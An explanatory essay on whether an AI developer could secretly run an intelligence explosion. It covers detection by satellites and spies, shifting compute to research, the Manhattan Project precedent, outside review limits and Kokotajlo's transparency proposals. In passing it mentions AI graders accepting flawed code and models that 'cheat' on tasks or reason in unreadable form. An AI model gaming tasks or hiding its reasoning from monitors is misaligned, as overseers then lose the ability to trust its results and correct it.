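Developers may also need customers to make their AI more capable. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI cannot become good at most things without practising them, and that the information it needs comes only from real-world use. Text about a task is often a poor substitute. A model can be trained on a great deal of negotiation advice without having a record of which moves worked in thousands of real negotiations. Programming is an exception because the code people put online is itself the finished work.

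Simulations may not help much, because researchers would still need to know whether success in them carries over to the real world. Reed notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on a standard set of programming tasks. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Models improving themselves in an isolated data centre could keep raising their scores while getting little better at anything outside it.

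If Reed is right, a developer could not secretly build AI that is better than people at everything. But the argument does not rule out a secret explosion in AI research itself, which relies heavily on programming and produces its own data from experiments. Kokotajlo makes this reply to worries about data in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A developer might therefore get far ahead in private and later have to release its models so they can learn other kinds of work. By then its lead in research might be very hard to close. The developer could also get some of the missing data by giving a few businesses private access, under contracts that kept the models' abilities confidential.

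### What data centres and spies would give away

Developers can't hide large data centres, because satellites can photograph them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in sites big enough for governments to require owners to declare them. But a data centre running AI systems that do research looks almost the same from above as one that serves customers. Developers would also have built most of the sites before an intelligence explosion began, so outsiders might see no sudden construction.

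A developer can change how it uses a data centre without changing anything visible. Suppose it spends 60% of its computing power on customers and 40% on research. It then trains a smaller model on the outputs of its best one, and the smaller model answers the same requests with a third of the computing power. Serving customers now takes 20% of the total, which leaves 80% for research. The developer has doubled its computing power for research without constructing a new building or losing customers.

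Outsiders could detect a company secretly shifting computing power from customers to research only if they knew how many requests it serves and how much computing power each one takes. Kokotajlo has suggested a law requiring companies to use at least 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. Inspectors enforcing it would have to measure how the computing power was split, so they would find a hidden shift even if nobody told them about a new model.

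Foreign governments could also find out through espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American data centres as highly exposed to spying, partly because China makes key components that it could tamper with. China's government might therefore know about an intelligence explosion before Congress did. This gives American officials less reason to hide one, since the rival they most wanted to keep it from might already know. However, spies who learn that a model exists may not have a copy of it, and they have no reason to tell the American public.

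The public might also notice an intelligence explosion at the next release. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that AI will become more useful fairly smoothly inside a company, while outsiders will see larger and larger jumps because releases won't become more frequent. A company could hide the largest jumps by selling only weaker models. It could also delay a release by saying that the new model cheats too much on its tasks to be safe for customers. That might be true, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was the real reason for the delay.

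### Whether officials would join in

Kokotajlo expects any developer that tries to keep AGI secret to tell the White House, even if its leaders have the worst intentions. A whistleblower could alarm a president who knows nothing about the project, and he might shut it down. If the developer has already told him that the technology is dangerous and must not reach China, he is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then improve the project's security and help discredit leaks. It would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak the secret.

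*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives more weight to the possibility that a company would hide its progress from the government to avoid a takeover. A developer that expected its staff to stay silent could avoid the risk of government control by telling nobody, but one that expected a leak would want the president's support beforehand.

In 2026 developers mostly told officials about their dangerous findings. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in today's cryptography. They had good reasons to keep the details from attackers, but this meant that companies and officials shared a secret about what unreleased models could do. The White House also did not publish its framework for testing new models until at least a month after finishing it. So the claim that officials would tolerate secrecy is believable.

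The president and government agencies seem unlikely to all agree on secrecy for long. A president might want to announce an American lead, and agencies that disagreed with the project could leak information about it. If the government paid for an intelligence explosion, some officials would need to inspect the work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* accepts this but still considers it unlikely that every important decision-maker would be well informed.

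### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Manhattan Project. He says that its leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. The history largely supports him. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but the army hid the money in broader requests for military spending. War Department officials told three House leaders about the project in February 1944 and four senators that June. A few more House members visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1945.

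Harry Truman's experience shows how well the Manhattan Project's secrecy worked. As a senator, he led an investigation into wasteful military spending, and in 1943 he agreed to leave one of the project's sites alone when the secretary of war asked him to. He became vice president in January 1945 without learning what the site was for. He got a full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after he became president.

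The leaders of Congress who heard about the atomic bomb agreed to keep paying for it and asked for few details. This suggests that the fear of losing funding was exaggerated, although Congress's leaders made that decision in the middle of a war. An AI developer might similarly overestimate how badly officials would react to news of an intelligence explosion.

Soviet intelligence learned much more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Other spies there included Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. When Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

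The secrecy around Allied fission research partly revealed it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Observers could draw a similar conclusion about an AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing test scores or loss curves after years of doing so.

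The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways, some of which make secrecy look harder for AI. The Manhattan Project had no customers or private investors, and the wartime press had agreed not to write about atomic energy. Most Americans did not know that anyone was trying to build an atomic bomb. By contrast, journalists, investors and rivals already know what to look for in AI. *Monday AI Radar 12*, a newsletter from February 2026, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as explicit about wanting to create an intelligence explosion.

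Other differences from the Manhattan Project make secrecy easier. An AI developer might need to hide a few months of work among a few dozen people, whereas the army had to hide a new industry for three years. The United States also made the bomb public by using it on Hiroshima, but an intelligence explosion need not end in a public event.

Theft would also matter more than it did with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 but needed four years to produce plutonium and build one. A country that stole a model's weights could run the model immediately if it had enough computing power.

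The largest difference between secret nuclear and AI projects is the threat they can pose to a country's own people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a president could not become a dictator using nuclear weapons, but could using superintelligent AI. He also thinks countries can control their bombs far better than their AI systems. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would set the atmosphere on fire, then calculated from known physics that it would not. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside a secret AI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation", because nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will develop in training.

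### Knowing that progress is fast, but not how fast or why

An intelligence explosion could be fully secret, meaning the public doesn't know it is happening, or partially secret, meaning people know that progress is fast but not how fast or what is causing it. Anthropic no longer has full secrecy, because METR has published evidence that the company's progress has roughly doubled. OpenAI has published a loss curve and announced its research intern. Safe Superintelligence could still have nearly full secrecy, if it has anything to conceal.

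Partial secrecy is much easier to keep than total secrecy. A developer can raise money, hire and talk openly about its ambitions while hiding what a government would need to know to decide whether to intervene. Employees may also feel less need to speak out, because the company has already told the public in general terms what it is doing.

A METR employee explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence how outside reviewers can miss problems even when companies cooperate. For a joint report on risks at four developers, METR had to send written questions, each with an obvious connection to the danger of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process, so it had little chance of finding a problem it had not thought of.

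Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. Once more people could discuss the findings, they raised many new considerations. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without having the plans.

Reporting delays also matter more as progress speeds up. If a developer were moving at ten times its old speed, public figures three months old would miss as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Even accurate quarterly reports could leave governments with a badly outdated picture of its capabilities.

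### Why Kokotajlo came to favour openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would make the race worse, because announcing a milestone would push rivals to go faster and the winner might be whoever took the most risks. He also hoped that responsible people would build AGI first. By April 2025 he had decided that rivals would race about as hard whatever they heard, and that even responsible people would be tempted to abuse the power it gave them.

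Secrecy also leaves the most important safety decisions to very few people. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen specialists to judge whether the newest models are safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He says they might have to decide whether an AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagree, for example, or whether to spend time and money retraining a model so that people can monitor its thinking. Both groups would have strong incentives to believe that the models were under control.

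In the AI Futures Project post he proposes commitments that would make secrecy difficult:

- Chief executives would say publicly that a secret intelligence explosion would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to attempt one.
- Once its models reached a set score, a company would keep a public list of its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use.
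- The company would publish its argument that the models were safe and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission.

He estimates that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would then go into checking the safety arguments and studying the models. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, but more people could challenge them.

A reader of the AI Futures Project post on the forum LessWrong doubts that this would stop power from concentrating, because the developer would still decide what goals to give a superintelligent AI, and whoever decides that holds the power. If the developer went public and tried to let everyone decide, the government might notice and take control. This is a good objection to relying on publicity alone, but a weaker argument for secrecy, because the developer or the president would hold the same power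 in secret and fewer people would know in time to object.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. The United States and China would agree to slow down, and developers would publish nearly all their AI research while keeping model weights secure. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this level of openness with two more secretive arrangements and estimates how much knowledge of methods would leak to secret projects under each.

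| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Methods that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results, but not the weights | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers confined to the site | About 14% |

The plan's estimates are rough and, it says, were not made by security experts. If they are anywhere near right, redacting reports protects less than a developer might hope, because researchers remember the ideas and can share them. To keep most methods secret, a country would have to stop its researchers from going home or communicating with anyone outside. The plan favors total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects.

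Total transparency would also soon erase the advantage a developer gains from a jump, because every rival could see the new method at once. Today that advantage gives the developer a reason to use a better method even if the method makes models harder to monitor.

Under the plan, leading developers would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, according to *Planned Obsolescence*. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no real procedure for making decisions but welcomes its openness. The critique notes that much of the AI safety field used to want knowledge of how AI works kept mostly secret.

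### The strongest case for secrecy

People in AI safety had good reasons for that older view. A model that can greatly speed up AI research would let a thief catch up quickly, so few people should know how it works. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers could include some working for a rival or a foreign government. They could collect the model's answers and use them to train another model, without stealing the weights. Monitoring and limits on use would reduce this risk but not remove it.

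The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to hide some findings than others. If a model can break widely used encryption, publishing the details before anyone has a fix would be reckless. Attackers would learn that an attack exists even from a general announcement. This risk is a reason to delay particular results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it doesn't justify hiding how fast research is moving.

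Disclosing an intelligence explosion could still make rivals speed up their research. Kokotajlo's claim that they are already racing as hard as they can is probably too strong. In September, a rumour about Anthropic's mathematics was enough to make OpenAI redirect several million dollars' worth of computing power. A developer that learned of a rival's intelligence explosion could move computing power from customers to research, raise more money or cut back its safety tests. It might do none of these if it thought the race was still close to normal.

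Secrecy could help a careful developer that was well ahead, because it could use its lead to work on safety without prompting rivals to try to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this idea some support, since teams in its model sometimes take fewer risks when they know less. But outsiders could not tell this developer from a careless one that was hiding its progress for its own benefit, and the careful developer would have very little help checking its work.

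A careful developer might not have enough time to make superintelligent AI safe while its lead is secret. Such a lead would probably last for months, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the safety work will probably take more than a year. With only human researchers, he thinks even a decade might be too short. An international agreement could provide that much time, but countries could not check that others were keeping to it if developers hid their research. His group puts the chance of anything like Plan A, which involves such an agreement, at only 5% to 20%. A few months of secrecy for a careful developer look more valuable to someone who thinks an agreement is out of reach.
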